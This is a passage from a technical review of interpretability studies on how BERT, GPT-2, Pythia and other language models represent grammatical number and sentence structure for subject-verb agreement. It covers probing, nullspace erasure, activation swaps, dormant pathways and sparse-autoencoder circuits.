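In the last layer, AlterRep scored 1.00 for completeness and 0.72 for selectivity, which gives a reliability of 0.83. It was the most reliable method in layers 10 to 12, but methods that can also change nonlinear information did better in layers 1 to 9.

The early layers could therefore show no effect because the method failed there. That explanation is less likely for the last three layers, where it is more plausible that BERT no longer uses the boundary. The results for layers 5 to 8 may even underestimate how much BERT relies on the boundary. This comparison is indirect, though, because Canby and colleagues changed the subject's number, not clause boundaries. Ravfogel and colleagues similarly warn that, although a positive result from their own method shows that the model uses the information, a negative one is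 harder to interpret because BERT's layers are not linear.

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) found a similar pattern for phrases in an earlier study, *Amnesic Probing*. They used iterative nullspace projection to erase information from BERT and measured how well it then predicted missing words. Probes could identify the start of a phrase with 86% accuracy and the end with 83%. But erasing this information from the last layer reduced word-prediction accuracy only from 57.7% to 56.9% for phrase starts and 56.2% for phrase ends. Erasing it did the most damage in layers 5 and 7 for starts and layer 6 for ends, which are among the layers where AlterRep affected agreement.

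The losses may be small partly because the erasure was incomplete. When Canby and colleagues used the same classifiers to erase a property and to reverse it, reliability was 0.46 for erasing and 0.83 for reversing.

*Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) treats causal studies of this kind, including the AlterRep experiment, as preliminary evidence that language models represent syntactic features. The evidence is stronger for BERT's middle layers than for language models in general, because two more recent studies found that other models can contain syntactic information without relying on it in the expected way.

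### Heads that find the subject

The smallest version of GPT-2 has four attention heads that consistently attend from a verb to its subject, so they seem like an obvious way for the model to use sentence structure. In *Do Syntax Heads Influence Model Behavior?*, Timkey and Linzen (2026) forced all four to attend only to a noun other than the subject and checked whether GPT-2 then treated that noun as the subject.

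They measured GPT-2's predictions for the word after the verb, rather than the verb's number. After "The flower by the bed is", for example, "blooming" fits the flower and "made" fits the bed. They scored the model's preference on a scale where 1 corresponds to its predictions after "The flower is" and 0 to those after "The bed is". The average score fell from 0.94 to 0.72 after the intervention, but GPT-2 still favoured the real subject.

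Redirecting the four subject heads also did not clearly affect this preference more than redirecting four random heads. The random heads had a larger effect in 12.3% of simulations, too often to rule out chance. A second measure, based on the probabilities of all possible next words, did show a significant difference. Timkey and Linzen suggest that the same information may be available elsewhere in the model, or that the heads mattered more earlier in training.

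### Brackets and a small agreement test

In *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026) studied hierarchy in a simpler setting. They trained small two-layer transformers with one attention head per layer on sequences of matched brackets. In a sequence such as ( [ { } ] ), each closing bracket must match the most recent bracket that is still open. The depth, or number of open brackets, after each symbol is 1, 2, 3, 2, 1 and 0.

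Probes could partly recover the depth, with a correlation of 0.67 between predicted and true values, and how far apart two brackets were in the hierarchy. But removing either the depth direction or the two dimensions most relevant to distance had almost no effect on accuracy. Removing two random dimensions lowered accuracy by about 20 percentage points.

In contrast, the models depended heavily on a single attention link. In the versions trained on harder sequences, blocking attention from the closing position to the matching open bracket lowered accuracy on distant pairs by 97 points, compared with 1.4 points for blocking a random link.

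The models may still have used the hierarchical information earlier, because the probes read the output of the final layer, after attention had already found the matching bracket. When Sharma and colleagues instead removed the probes' directions from the calculation of the attention weights, the share of attention on the matching bracket dropped by 0.78 to 0.89. They conclude that the attention mechanism probably uses this information. As in BERT, changing information late in the model can have little effect even if an earlier step depended on it.

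They then ran a small pilot on subject-verb agreement with the same kind of model. Each sentence had one subject and up to three prepositional phrases, whose nouns could be singular or plural. All four training runs reached 99.2% to 99.4% accuracy, regardless of the number of phrases. In three of them, blocking attention from the verb position to the subject in the second layer reduced accuracy to chance. In the fourth, the researchers had to block it in both layers to get the same result.

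Sharma and colleagues report that hierarchical information was again readable but not needed. For agreement, however, they base this claim on probe results rather than on ablating that information. A probe for the number of intervening phrases worked on familiar kinds of sentences but failed on new ones. A model can follow the agreement rule without counting these phrases, so this result is weak evidence about whether the model uses sentence structure.

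The pilot is therefore weak evidence against the results for BERT. Its sentences had no relative clauses. Equal accuracy with zero to three phrases rules out agreement with the nearest noun but, if the subject always comes first, not agreement with the first noun. The first-noun shortcut would also have worked on BERT's test sentences, but if BERT had used it, changing the clause boundary would have made no difference.

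## Reversing the subject's number along a direction in the model

Changing the clause boundary raised BERT's average probability of error by at most 14 percentage points, so the right verb usually remained more probable than the wrong one. Changing the encoded number has a much larger effect. Several studies have found a direction or a small subspace that separates singular from plural subjects, and moving a model's state along it can make the wrong verb the more probable one in most sentences.

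### Erasing number at the noun and at the gap

Lasri, Pimentel and colleagues (2022), in *Probing for the Usage of Grammatical Number*, erased number from BERT-base's hidden states on Wikipedia sentences collected by Linzen and colleagues. They hid the verb, as in "The boy that holds the keys ___ to the movies", and checked whether BERT gave "goes" a higher probability than "go". To erase number, they applied iterative nullspace projection until a linear classifier could no longer distinguish singular from plural. For nouns, this removed between 17 and 70 directions from a 768-dimensional state, depending on the layer.

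The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy BERT lost when they erased number at the subject noun or at the gap.

| Layer | Erased at the noun | Erased at the gap |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 32 | 4 |
| 5 | 29 | 0 |
| 6 | 22 | 1 |
| 7 | 9 | 0 |
| 8 | 4 | 0 |
| 9 | 0 | 9 |
| 10 | 0 | 29 |
| 11 | 0 | 33 |
| 12 | 0 | 23 |

BERT depends on the grammatical number stored at the noun in the lower layers and at the gap in the top layers. As a control, Lasri and colleagues removed the same number of random directions. Above layer 0, this never lowered accuracy by more than one point.

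Between layers 6 and 8, the noun stops affecting agreement. The clause boundary affects agreement in layers 5 to 8. This overlap fits the idea that BERT selects a noun in its middle layers and passes that noun's number to the gap.

In layers 7 and 8, erasing number at either the subject or the gap does little harm. Other words may carry the information at that point, or the subject and the gap may each hold a copy that can replace the other. When Lasri and colleagues blocked attention from the gap to the subject in layers 6 to 10, performance fell by only about 10 points. Blocking attention from every word to the subject lowered it by up to about 40 points, with the largest drop for layers 2 to 8. Much of the information therefore seems to reach the gap through other words, although the broader block also cuts off everything else about the subject.

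BERT also stores number differently for nouns and verbs. Removing the noun directions at the gap had no effect, nor did removing the verb directions at the noun. In the first six layers, the two kinds of direction are roughly opposite, perhaps because the ending "-s" marks plural nouns but singular verbs. In later layers, they are mostly at right angles. If a single internal cause carries number from subject to verb in BERT, its form must change between the noun and the gap.

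### From 92% correct to 85% incorrect

A model that has lost the subject's number can only guess or fall back on a default. Hao and Linzen (2023), in *Verb Conjugation in Transformers Is Determined by Linear Encodings of Subject Number*, tried to reverse the number instead. They found directions b₁, b₂ and so on by nullspace projection, measured the state's coordinate λ along each one, and computed:

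new state = old state − α × Σ λⱼbⱼ

Setting α = 1 makes the coordinates zero, and α = 2 reverses their signs without changing their size. The main results use eight directions and α = 5, the setting with the largest effect. This turns a coordinate of 1 into −4, so the intervention both reverses the subject's number and exaggerates the opposite number.

Hao and Linzen tested BERT on the relative-clause sentences from the AlterRep experiment. They learned the directions from 4,000 states at the subject's position and repeated the experiment five times with new samples. When they changed every word's state in layer 8, BERT's accuracy fell from 91.7% to 15.4%.

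Changing only the subject's state in layer 8 left BERT 57.5% correct. This figure is probably an average over two kinds of sentence that respond differently. In "The author that the teachers admire ___ happy", only "author" shows the number of the main subject, and changing its state in any of layers 0 to 6 brought accuracy close to zero. In "The author that admires the teachers ___ happy", the embedded verb "admires" also shows the subject's number. Changing the state of "author" in these sentences had no effect, either alone or together with the state of "admires".

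Hao and Linzen conclude that an additional cue makes BERT spread the subject's number over several word positions in the middle layers. Their successful change to all positions in layer 8 supports this, but changing "author" and "admires" together may have failed for another reason. In layer 0, each state represents only its own word, so no other word carries the number of "author". Reversing the number of both words in that layer should therefore have reversed the number of the main verb. But the directions they used came from nouns, and Lasri and colleagues had found that BERT stores the number of verbs differently, so the intervention may not have made "admires" plural.

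BERT can infer the subject's number from an embedded verb as well as from the subject noun. When the embedded verb's form shows that number, BERT can still choose the right form for the verb it is predicting after an intervention has reversed the noun's number. Grammar permits this inference because both verbs have the same subject.

The noun directions had no effect in layers 10 to 12. When Hao and Linzen learned new directions at the gap and applied them there in layer 12, accuracy fell to 7.6%. This agrees with earlier evidence that information about number moves to the gap and is encoded differently there. The main result also held for 25 versions of BERT trained from different random starting weights.

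A further control tested whether the number directions encode anything besides number. Changing the representations of words other than nouns and verbs along these directions did not make BERT worse at predicting those words, whereas changing them along eight random directions increased its perplexity, a measure of prediction error, by a factor of 52.8. This comparison may somewhat overstate how specific the directions are to number, because multiplying the words' coordinates by −4 changes almost nothing if those coordinates are already near zero.

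### One axis in six models

Schiffman (2026), in *Transformers Converge to Invariant Algorithmic Cores*, looked for a number direction in six models that read from left to right, from GPT-2 Small with 124 million parameters to Qwen2.5 with 32 billion. The method takes the state at the last word of a prompt and searches for directions that meet two conditions. The states must differ along them from one prompt to another, and small changes along them must affect the model's preference for plural verbs:

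preference = (score of "are" + score of "were") − (score of "is" + score of "was")

These scores are the model's outputs before it converts them into probabilities. Schiffman built 1,200 prompts such as "The key to the cabinets", each with an attractor opposite in number to the subject, and used half to find the direction and half to test it. In every model, one direction was at least 40 times as strong as the next, measured by how much the states vary along a direction and how much that variation affects the verb.

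The tests keep only this axis, remove it, or flip the state to its opposite side. The results below give the probability that the model's preference for plural verbs is stronger after a plural prompt than after a singular one. A value of 1 is perfect, 0.5 is chance, and 0 is complete reversal.

| Model | Layer of the axis | Original | Axis only | Axis removed | Axis flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
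| GPT-2 Small | 11 of 12 | 0.91 | 0.99 | 0.24 | 0.04 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 22 of 24 | 0.93 | 1.00 | 0.22 | 0.02 |
| GPT-2 Large | 36 of 36 | 0.92 | 0.98 | 0.24 | 0.02 |
| LLaMA-3.1 8B | 28 of 32 | 0.81 | 0.92 | 0.21 | 0.09 |
| Gemma-2 9B | 42 of 42 | 0.89 | 0.98 | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 62 of 64 | 0.89 | 0.95 | 0.21 | 0.08 |

For "The key next to the cabinets", reversing the subject's number along this direction lowered the probability of "is" from 0.51 to 0.01 and raised the probability of "are" from 0.06 to 0.75.

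Agreement improves when only the axis is kept and falls below chance when the axis is removed. Since the attractor's number is always the opposite of the subject's, both results would follow if the rest of the state favoured the attractor's number, much as the short-range units did in the recurrent network.

The axis appears only in the last eighth of the layers, and in two models only in the final layer. By then a model must have turned information about the sentence into a preference between verb forms, so a direction that separates "are" from "is" is less surprising there than at the subject noun. Schiffman points out, however, that later nonlinear layers could have made several directions necessary, and that the direction the output layer uses to separate the verb forms failed the removal test. Flipping the axis during free text generation also produced errors with verbs that weren't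 used to find it, such as "artificial intelligence have". The axis therefore represents more than a choice between four words, but it could still mean "a plural verb comes next" rather than "the subject is plural".

### What prompts with broken word order can show

Some of the prompts are deliberately ungrammatical, such as "There key near the boxes". Schiffman included them to test whether the models follow the head noun when they can't rely on its usual position. The three GPT-2 models scored about 0.97 on these prompts, at least as well as on the grammatical ones. The newer models scored lower on them than on the grammatical prompts. LLaMA-3.1 fell from 0.78 to 0.68, Gemma-2 from 0.90 to 0.77 and Qwen2.5 from 0.86 to 0.77.

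These scores provide little evidence about whether the models use sentence structure, because "key" is still the first noun, and a model that always matched the verb to the first noun would get every such prompt right. The phrase "key near the boxes" also keeps its normal order, and "near" still marks "boxes" as an unlikely subject. No standard English sentence begins this way, so grammar does not determine which verb should follow. High scores show that models can still make the verb agree when the sentence is broken, but a cue would explain that at least as well as a rule. The newer models' lower scores could mean that they depend more on a well-formed sentence, or only that they predict something other than a verb at that point.

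Another template, "In this ancient kingdom, the key to the cabinets", puts a different noun first. Because "kingdom" is singular in every prompt, a model that relied on it alone could not distinguish the singular prompts from the plural ones. But the word could still push every prompt towards "is" without affecting the ranking that the score measures. In "The key that guards the cabinets", the verb "guards" provides the kind of extra cue that protected BERT from the reversal. A stricter test would put a noun before the subject and vary its number, as in "The boxes that the key".

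### How a swap can succeed by the wrong route

A swap that perfectly reverses the verb's number may still not use the model's normal mechanism. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) showed that changing a subspace can activate a "dormant parallel pathway", a route to the output that is inactive on ordinary inputs.

The toy model used earlier to compare probing, ablation and patching illustrates this with one change. A and B are again +1 after "The keys to the cabinet" and −1 after "The key to the cabinet", but the gap is now 2A + 5C − 4. Because C is always 1, the gaps are still 3 and −1, and number still affects the verb only through A.

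Suppose an experimenter intervenes on a direction in which B and C change by equal amounts. B carries number but does not affect the verb, while C affects the verb but carries no number. The table shows the results of applying the same three tests to this direction, keeping or removing it relative to the average state.

| Intervention on B and C together | Gap after "keys" | Gap after "key" |
|---|---|---|
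| None | 3 | −1 |
| Keep only this direction | 3.5 | −1.5 |
| Remove it | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Flip it | −2 | 4 |

The direction passes every test, although A keeps its original value when flipping the direction reverses the verb. Removing the direction even puts the two prompts in the wrong order, as removing the axis did in the six models. Keeping, removing and flipping a direction therefore cannot rule out a hidden route.

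How the researcher chose the direction also matters. Schiffman's method considers only directions along which the states vary on real prompts. In the toy model, it would select A and B but not C. In the real models, the axis nearly coincides with the difference between the average plural and average singular states. Hao and Linzen trained classifiers on the states without considering the effect on the verb, so nothing in their method favored dormant directions either. However, quadrupling the coordinates could push BERT into states that no normal sentence produces.

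The danger is greater when a method trains the direction to change the output, as distributed alignment search (DAS) does. DAS adjusts a direction until swapping the model's state along it between two prompts makes the model answer one prompt with the answer to the other.

### A benchmark with planted pathways

Normally nobody knows which route an intervention has used. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, solved this by planting hidden routes in GPT-2 Small, Pythia-1.4B, Pythia-6.9B and Qwen2.5-7B. A planted unit computes

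activity = max(0, u · x − b)

where x is the input to a later layer at the last word, u is a direction and b is slightly larger than any value of u · x on the benchmark prompts. The unit is therefore silent on all of them and the model's answers do not change, but an intervention that pushes the state past b activates it. If a swap gives the desired verb only while the planted units are on, it is a wrong-mechanism success.

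The agreement task used prompts such as "The keys near the cabinet", with 47 noun pairs, eight prepositions and singular or plural attractors. Liu and Chen built four kinds of pathway. Three make individual units behave abnormally, either by adding new units or by pushing existing neurons beyond their normal range. The fourth uses 128 existing neurons and keeps each within its normal range, so only their combination is unusual.

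The next table gives the percentage of successful DAS swaps on the agreement task in which a planted pathway supplied more than half of the preference for the new verb. This criterion is slightly looser than the one for a wrong-mechanism success, which requires the verb to change back when the pathway is off.

| Model | Trained without pathways, abnormal units | Trained with pathways, abnormal units | Trained with pathways, normal range |
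|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 2–3 | 0–7 | 7 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 2–3 | 17–26 | 18 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 13–24 | 46–47 | 14 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 4–13 | 47–76 | 38 |

In the first column, DAS learned its direction in the original model, and the researchers then applied that direction at up to four times its normal strength with the pathways in place. On a second task, choosing "he" or "she", 81% to 100% of the successes relied on abnormal-unit pathways when DAS had trained with them. Liu and Chen attribute the lower rates for agreement in GPT-2 to a strong natural signal for number, which makes training less likely to find a shortcut.

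These figures show that a high success rate for a trained direction is weak evidence about the model's own mechanism. They can't be used to estimate how often real models have hidden routes, because the researchers added the routes themselves.

### Which controls answer the objection

Both BERT studies used random directions as a control. This control shows that the effect is specific to the number directions and does not come from general damage, but it does not rule out a dormant pathway, because a random direction is unlikely to activate one. Measuring how far the altered state lies from natural states does not help much either. On the agreement task, the simplest distance measures scored 0.20 to 0.62 at separating interventions that succeeded through the wrong mechanism from genuine successes, where 0.5 is chance.

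Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, recommend comparing the effect of swapping a learned direction with the effect of copying the whole state from the other prompt. The model itself produces the whole state, and copying it involves no training. In the toy model, copying the whole state lowers the gap by 4, from 3 to −1, while swapping only the direction through B and C lowers it by 5. Swapping the rest of the state would raise it by 1. Tanyel and Ayvaz prove that such effects approximately add up, so a part can exceed the whole only if the remainder changes the output in the opposite direction. Just before the output, DAS with its usual training objective exceeded the whole-state effect on almost all their tasks. Training it to match the model's own effect removed most of the excess. An excess is therefore a warning that the objective has inflated the result, but it does not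 prove that a dormant pathway is responsible.

Liu and Chen also test the later layers directly by limiting each neuron to the range it has on ordinary prompts with the same answer, then measuring how much of the verb preference disappears. On subject-verb agreement, the test scored 0.88 to 1.00 at identifying interventions that succeeded through the wrong mechanism when that mechanism pushed individual neurons outside their ordinary ranges. When every neuron stayed within its range, the score fell to about 0.64 in the three larger models.

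They then applied the test to models without planted pathways. Almost no successful agreement swaps relied on abnormal activity, whether the swap copied the whole state, shifted it by the average difference between singular and plural, or used ordinary DAS. That average shift is close to Schiffman's axis, so the result supports the view that the axis works through the pathway the models normally use. Abnormal activity was more common when the researchers prevented DAS from using the strongest direction of natural variation and the number direction it had already found. In Qwen2.5-7B, 49 of the 154 swaps that still succeeded appeared to depend on abnormal activity. The test would almost always miss a pathway that used an unusual combination of normal values, so it cannot rule out that other swaps used such a pathway.

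### One variable or one rule

Even if every swap worked through the mechanism the model normally uses, the experiments would show only that one variable determines the verb's number. That variable could be the sum of several cues rather than the output of a single rule.

The evidence so far is consistent with such a total. In BERT, an embedded verb can preserve the correct choice of verb form after an intervention reverses the subject noun's number. In the six models, the position along the axis is graded and predicts the strength of the verb preference almost linearly, whereas a simple record of the subject's number would need only two values. However, graded values could also reflect how confident a model is about which noun is the subject, so they are not conclusive evidence of a total.

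A better test would observe what changes the value on the axis, without intervening on the axis itself. For example, researchers could compare the value after "The toys of the boy" and "The toys that the boy", the pair Linzen and colleagues used on their recurrent network. If the value switched from plural to singular, and continued to do so in longer and less familiar clauses, neither noun's position could explain the switch. In BERT, researchers could change the clause-boundary information in layer 7 and then read the number at the gap in layer 11. That would show whether sentence structure sets the variable that determines the verb.

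## Sparse features that carry number across clauses and phrases

The axis in the six models appears only in their last layers, so it cannot show how a model finds the subject's number and brings it to the verb. To trace those earlier steps, researchers want components that each represent one thing, but single neurons often represent several. *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (Solinsky and Pakhomov, 2026) gives the example of an image classifier in which one neuron responded strongly to both lipstick and wild boars. This can happen because a model may store a property along a direction across many neurons, so each neuron contributes to many properties.

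### Rewriting a state as a few features

Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, looked for such directions in Pythia-70M, a small transformer with six layers and 512 values in each word's vector. They used sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that takes a state x from the model and rewrites it as a sum:

x = f₁v₁ + f₂v₂ + … + b + error

Each v is a fixed direction, which researchers call a feature, and each f is the strength of that feature in the current state. The constant b is the same for every state, and the error is the part of the state that the features don't reproduce. These autoencoders had 32,768 features for states of only 512 values. Training penalised large errors and high total feature strength, so most features were at zero on any given word. On average, between 3 and 215 features were active, depending on the part of the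 model.

For example, suppose a state has two values and the autoencoder has three features: "plural noun" (1, 0), "person" (0, 1) and "a verb comes next" (0.6, 0.8). The autoencoder can write the state (1.2, 1.7) as 2 × (0.6, 0.8) plus an error of (0, 0.1), with only "a verb comes next" active. Reading each value separately would instead suggest a plural noun for people.

People label a feature by looking at the words on which it is strongest and the words whose probability changes most when the feature is removed. Raters gave the features most important for agreement an average interpretability score of 62.3 out of 100, compared with 30.2 for the most important neurons. But they often labelled features by topic and overlooked grammatical patterns such as "plural nouns".

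### Scoring features on four agreement tasks

Marks and colleagues adapted four kinds of prompt from Finlayson and colleagues:

| Task | Example | Verb forms compared |
|---|---|---|
| Simple agreement | The parents | is, are |
| Inside a relative clause | The athlete that the managers | likes, like |
| Across a relative clause | The athlete that the managers like | does, do |
| Across a prepositional phrase | The secretaries near the cars | has, have |

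Each prompt had a partner that differed only in the subject's number, and a feature's score was its indirect effect on the gap between the two verb forms. Patching every feature at every word would take too long, so the researchers estimated the effect from the slope of the gap, which shows how fast the gap changes as the feature grows:

estimated effect = slope × (value on the partner − value on this prompt)

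An estimate based on one slope can be wrong. Suppose a feature has no effect until its strength passes 1, after which each unit adds 1 to the gap. Raising it from 0 to 3 adds 2 to the gap, but the slope at 0 is 0, so the estimate is 0. The average slope from 0 to 3 is 2/3, and multiplying that by 3 gives the correct answer, 2. Marks and colleagues averaged ten slopes, a method known as integrated gradients. They then kept every feature and error term whose score passed a threshold.

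To test a circuit, they set everything outside it to its average value and calculated:

faithfulness = (gap with the circuit − gap with nothing) / (gap of the full model − gap with nothing)

"Nothing" here means that every component is set to its average. If the preference for the right verb is 4 in the full model, 3 in the circuit alone and 0 in the fully averaged model, faithfulness is 0.75. To measure completeness, they applied the same formula to everything except the circuit. The ideal result is 0, because a higher result means that other components can also produce the preference for the right verb.

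Fewer than 100 features and error terms accounted for most of the model's preference, whereas it took about 1,500 neurons to account for half. Removing a few of the features eliminated the preference, but hundreds of neurons had to be removed to do the same.

The comparison favours features less than it appears to, because the feature circuits also depended on error terms, each of which is a whole vector, whereas a neuron is a single value. When Marks and colleagues removed the error terms from the running total that passes between layers, performance collapsed. They also measured faithfulness only from layer 2 upwards, because earlier features often respond to particular words that may not occur in the test sentences. The scores therefore provide little evidence about how the model first recognises a plural noun.

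### From the subject to the verb across a relative clause

For "The athlete that the managers like", Marks and colleagues labelled a small circuit by hand and described four steps:

1. At "athlete", features in the word's initial vector and the early layers detect a singular noun.
2. At "that", other features detect the start of a clause or phrase that modifies the subject.
3. At "like", the last word of the clause, attention brings in the subject's number.
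4. Features at the same position raise the probability of matching verb forms, such as "does".

The circuit has 86 nodes and a faithfulness of 0.21. Marks and colleagues chose a high threshold to keep the labelling manageable, so the account leaves out almost four fifths of the preference, though the steps it describes may be real.

"That" appears in both prompts of a pair, so a feature that responded only to "that" would have the same value in both and an indirect effect of zero. To enter the circuit, the features at "that" in the second step must also vary with the number of the noun before it.

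Solinsky and Pakhomov trained their own autoencoders on Pythia-70M and found features of this kind. One activates more strongly on the word after a singular subject, and another on the word after a plural subject. The two have opposing effects on a feature that promotes plural verbs (number 429 in the fifth attention layer). Information about number also passes directly from the subject to the last word. The researchers did not find longer chains, even in 11-token sentences with more words inside the clause.

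Evidence from a larger model, Gemma 2B, also supports the attention step. *On the Similarity of Circuits across Languages* reports that later neurons in this model read the number signal from an attention head and promote the matching verb.

### The same features for clauses and phrases

The circuit for "The secretaries near the cars" shares over 85% of its features with the circuit for relative clauses. Many of the shared features detect both "near" and "that". A grammatical rule could explain this overlap, because in both structures the verb agrees with the noun that the phrase or clause modifies. But in these prompts, the model could also produce it by simply carrying forward the first noun's number after a word such as "that" or "near".

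Agreement inside a relative clause looks more like simple agreement. In both "The athlete that the managers" and "The parents", number features at the subject feed directly into features that promote a verb form. The subject is the last word in both, which supports the view that much of the difference between near and distant agreement in GPT-2 comes from the subject's position rather than a separate grammatical mechanism. Solinsky and Pakhomov found that simple agreement and agreement inside the clause share some of the features that promote verb forms, although agreement inside the clause uses a few of its own.

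The route through "that" causes errors when the next verb belongs to the relative clause. In Pythia-70M, feature 429 becomes active on every word of the clause after a plural main subject. In "The lawyers that the minister", the next verb should agree with "minister", but feature 429 still promotes the plural. When Solinsky and Pakhomov removed the feature from the last word of such prompts, the preference for singular verbs grew and much of the main subject's interference disappeared. Nobody had run the equivalent test in the recurrent network, where the main subject's stored number seemed to cause the errors on the clause's verb.

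Another feature followed the number of the noun inside the clause on ordinary prompts, much like the short-range units in the recurrent network. Setting it to a high value at the end of "The athlete that the managers like" strongly promoted plural verbs, so it would look like part of the circuit to someone who hadn't checked its normal values.

### Other searches for the circuit

In *RelP*, Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025) repeated the search on three of the four tasks, scoring features with relevance patching. This method replaces the slope with a coefficient computed by treating some nonlinear operations as constants. On another task, its scores for MLP outputs in GPT-2 Large had a correlation of 0.956 with the results of actual patching, compared with 0.006 for scores from a single slope.

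For agreement in Pythia-70M, relevance patching was about as faithful as integrated gradients and needed less computation. About 100 features again accounted for most of the preference, and about 1,500 neurons for half. The result therefore holds under both scoring methods, but the check is not fully independent because Rezaei Jafari and colleagues used the same autoencoders and kinds of sentence.

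Africa (2025), in *Identifying a Circuit for Verb Conjugation in GPT-2*, looked for a circuit of attention heads in GPT-2 Small, using prompts such as "Alice" and "Alice and Bob". He ranked the model's 144 heads by the effect of patching each one, then went through them in that order, adding each head to the circuit if it improved accuracy. He gave the heads outside the circuit values from randomly chosen prompts.

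For singular subjects, a circuit of 12 attention heads reached an accuracy of 0.65, compared with 0.70 for the full model. For plural subjects, a circuit of 23 heads reached only 0.53, compared with 0.88. Guessing would give 0.50, so the plural circuit recovered 3 of the 38 percentage points by which the full model beats guessing. With plural subjects, negation, pronouns and other variations combined, even 125 heads reached only 0.80, compared with 1.00 for the full model.

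Africa is sceptical of conclusions from the weaker circuits, because adding heads one at a time can miss heads that help only in combination. The prompts also test agreement only in a limited way. None of the examples has an attractor, and "Alice and Bob" is plural because of "and", so a head could help just by detecting that word. The study offers little evidence for or against the route in Pythia-70M.

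### Is only the plural marked?

Linguists distinguish two ways of representing a contrast such as singular and plural. A binary system gives each value its own mark, while a privative system marks only one value and uses the absence of that mark for the other. Solinsky and Pakhomov argue that language models use a privative system that marks only the plural.

They looked for features of the subject noun's initial vector that affect the verb. They swapped one feature's value between the two prompts of a pair and measured how much of the difference in verb preference the swap reproduced, averaged over 367 verb pairs. A score of 1 means it reproduced the whole difference. In Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B, every feature that passed their threshold of 0.2 was a plural feature. Llama-3.1-8B had one singular feature, for agreement inside a relative clause.

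The table gives the scores for the strongest plural feature in each model. The first score is the effect of lowering the feature when the subject is plural, and the second is the effect of raising it when the subject is singular.

| Model | Across a relative clause | Across a prepositional phrase | Inside a relative clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 0.64 / 0.21 | 0.63 / 0.26 | 0.74 / 0.19 |
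| Gemma-2-2B | 0.56 / 0.26 | 0.47 / 0.25 | 1.10 / 0.37 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.46 / 0.69 | 0.33 / 0.67 | 0.88 / 0.96 |

In Pythia and Gemma, removing the plural mark had a larger effect than adding it, while in Llama adding it had the larger effect. Either result is weak evidence for a privative system, in which a single feature marks the plural and nothing marks the singular. In such a system, adding and removing that feature should both score 1.

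Alternatively, the model may need several plural features together to produce a plural verb, which would explain why removing one has a large effect and adding one has little. Pythia-70M had eight plural features for agreement across a relative clause. The effects of lowering each one separately add up to 3.6 times the whole difference, so the features do not act independently.

The near-absence of singular features is better evidence, but the autoencoder could be the cause. Suppose a state has two values. The first identifies the word "key", and the second is 1 for plural and −1 for singular, so "key" is (1, −1) and "keys" is (1, 1). This model marks singular and plural equally. An autoencoder could describe "key" with a single feature, (1, −1), and "keys" with that feature plus a "plural" feature, (0, 2). It would have no singular feature, because the feature for "key" already includes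 the singular value. Training that rewards describing each state with few features could favour this solution.

The asymmetry also takes a different form at the verb. The most important verb feature in Pythia-70M promotes singular verbs, and plural subjects lead to plural verbs mainly by suppressing it. Solinsky and Pakhomov could not identify what activates this feature by default. They also found some singular noun features in Pythia-70M when they tested their longest sentences.

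### The same margins with opposite defaults

Jumelet and colleagues found that the recurrent network favoured singular verbs almost everywhere when they kept only the contribution of its constants. This fits a privative plural, in which only the plural is marked and the singular is the default. The evidence from GPT-2 seems to point the other way. Finlayson and colleagues suggested a plural default because GPT-2's margins were larger for plural subjects, and in Africa's test it was also more accurate on plural subjects.

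However, a margin combines the default with what the subject adds. The table shows two invented models, and positive values favour the plural verb.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Gap with no information about number | −1 | 1.5 |
| Change from a plural subject | +5 | +2.5 |
| Change from a singular subject | 0 | −2.5 |
| Gap after a plural subject | 4 | 4 |
| Gap after a singular subject | −1 | −1 |

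Models A and B both favour the right verb by 4 after plural subjects and by 1 after singular ones. Model A has a singular default and marks only the plural, while model B has a plural default and marks both numbers. The margins in GPT-2 fit either model, so to tell them apart, researchers have to remove the information about number and see which verb GPT-2 then favours.

Solinsky and Pakhomov changed one feature at a time, so other plural features could still affect the verb. Removing all the number features from the subject at once would test the default in Pythia, Gemma and Llama more directly. Jumelet and colleagues' test came close to this.

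The source of the asymmetry is also uncertain. Solinsky and Pakhomov think it probably reflects the language that models and people learn from. They cite the linguist Joseph Greenberg's generalisation that when a language suspends number agreement because of word order, the verb is singular. Because English plural verbs usually have the same form as infinitives, a model may also give "like" a high probability for reasons unrelated to the subject's number. This could enlarge GPT-2's plural margins even if the model doesn't treat plural subjects as the default.

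### What depends on the autoencoder

An autoencoder can reproduce a model's states accurately without finding the parts the model uses. Solinsky and Pakhomov's autoencoders explained 80% to 90% of the variance in most parts of Pythia-70M. They explained about the same share in a copy of the model with random weights, which cannot have any features for grammatical number.

Pythia-70M's plural features differ by topic, but their number is uncertain. One is strongest on words for people, such as "workers" and "children", another on words for objects, such as "lamps" and "buckets", and a third on words about art and religion. If the model really stores the plural separately for each topic, no single feature of the initial vector could mark the plural in general. But some pairs of features behaved almost identically, and Solinsky and Pakhomov suspect that the autoencoder had split one feature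 into two. In Gemma and Llama, a single plural feature dominated in all three constructions.

The circuits show how number travels from a noun to the verb, but they also leave out how attention selects that noun as the subject. Solinsky and Pakhomov expected to find a feature that marks a noun as the subject and directs attention to it. They examined a head that carries much of the number information from the subject to the last word, and removed each of the 1,024 features of its query, the vector that determines where the head attends. Removing a feature weakened the link by more than half for about 11.0% of the features, compared with 11.6% for random directions, so the autoencoder had found nothing specific to subjects.

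Small circuits may not require an autoencoder. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, noticed that earlier comparisons had used MLP outputs, where each value mixes the contributions of many neurons. They instead examined the neurons inside the MLPs of Llama-3.1-8B on the same four tasks. This change alone made the circuits about 100 times smaller, and with relevance patching, about 200 neurons gave nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness. The circuits they built from autoencoder features were about the same size, and tests on two Gemma models supported the same conclusion. Neurons are part of the model, so a circuit of neurons has no reconstruction error and does not depend on the choice of autoencoder.

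## The eighteen-neuron circuit in Pythia-1b and its formation in training

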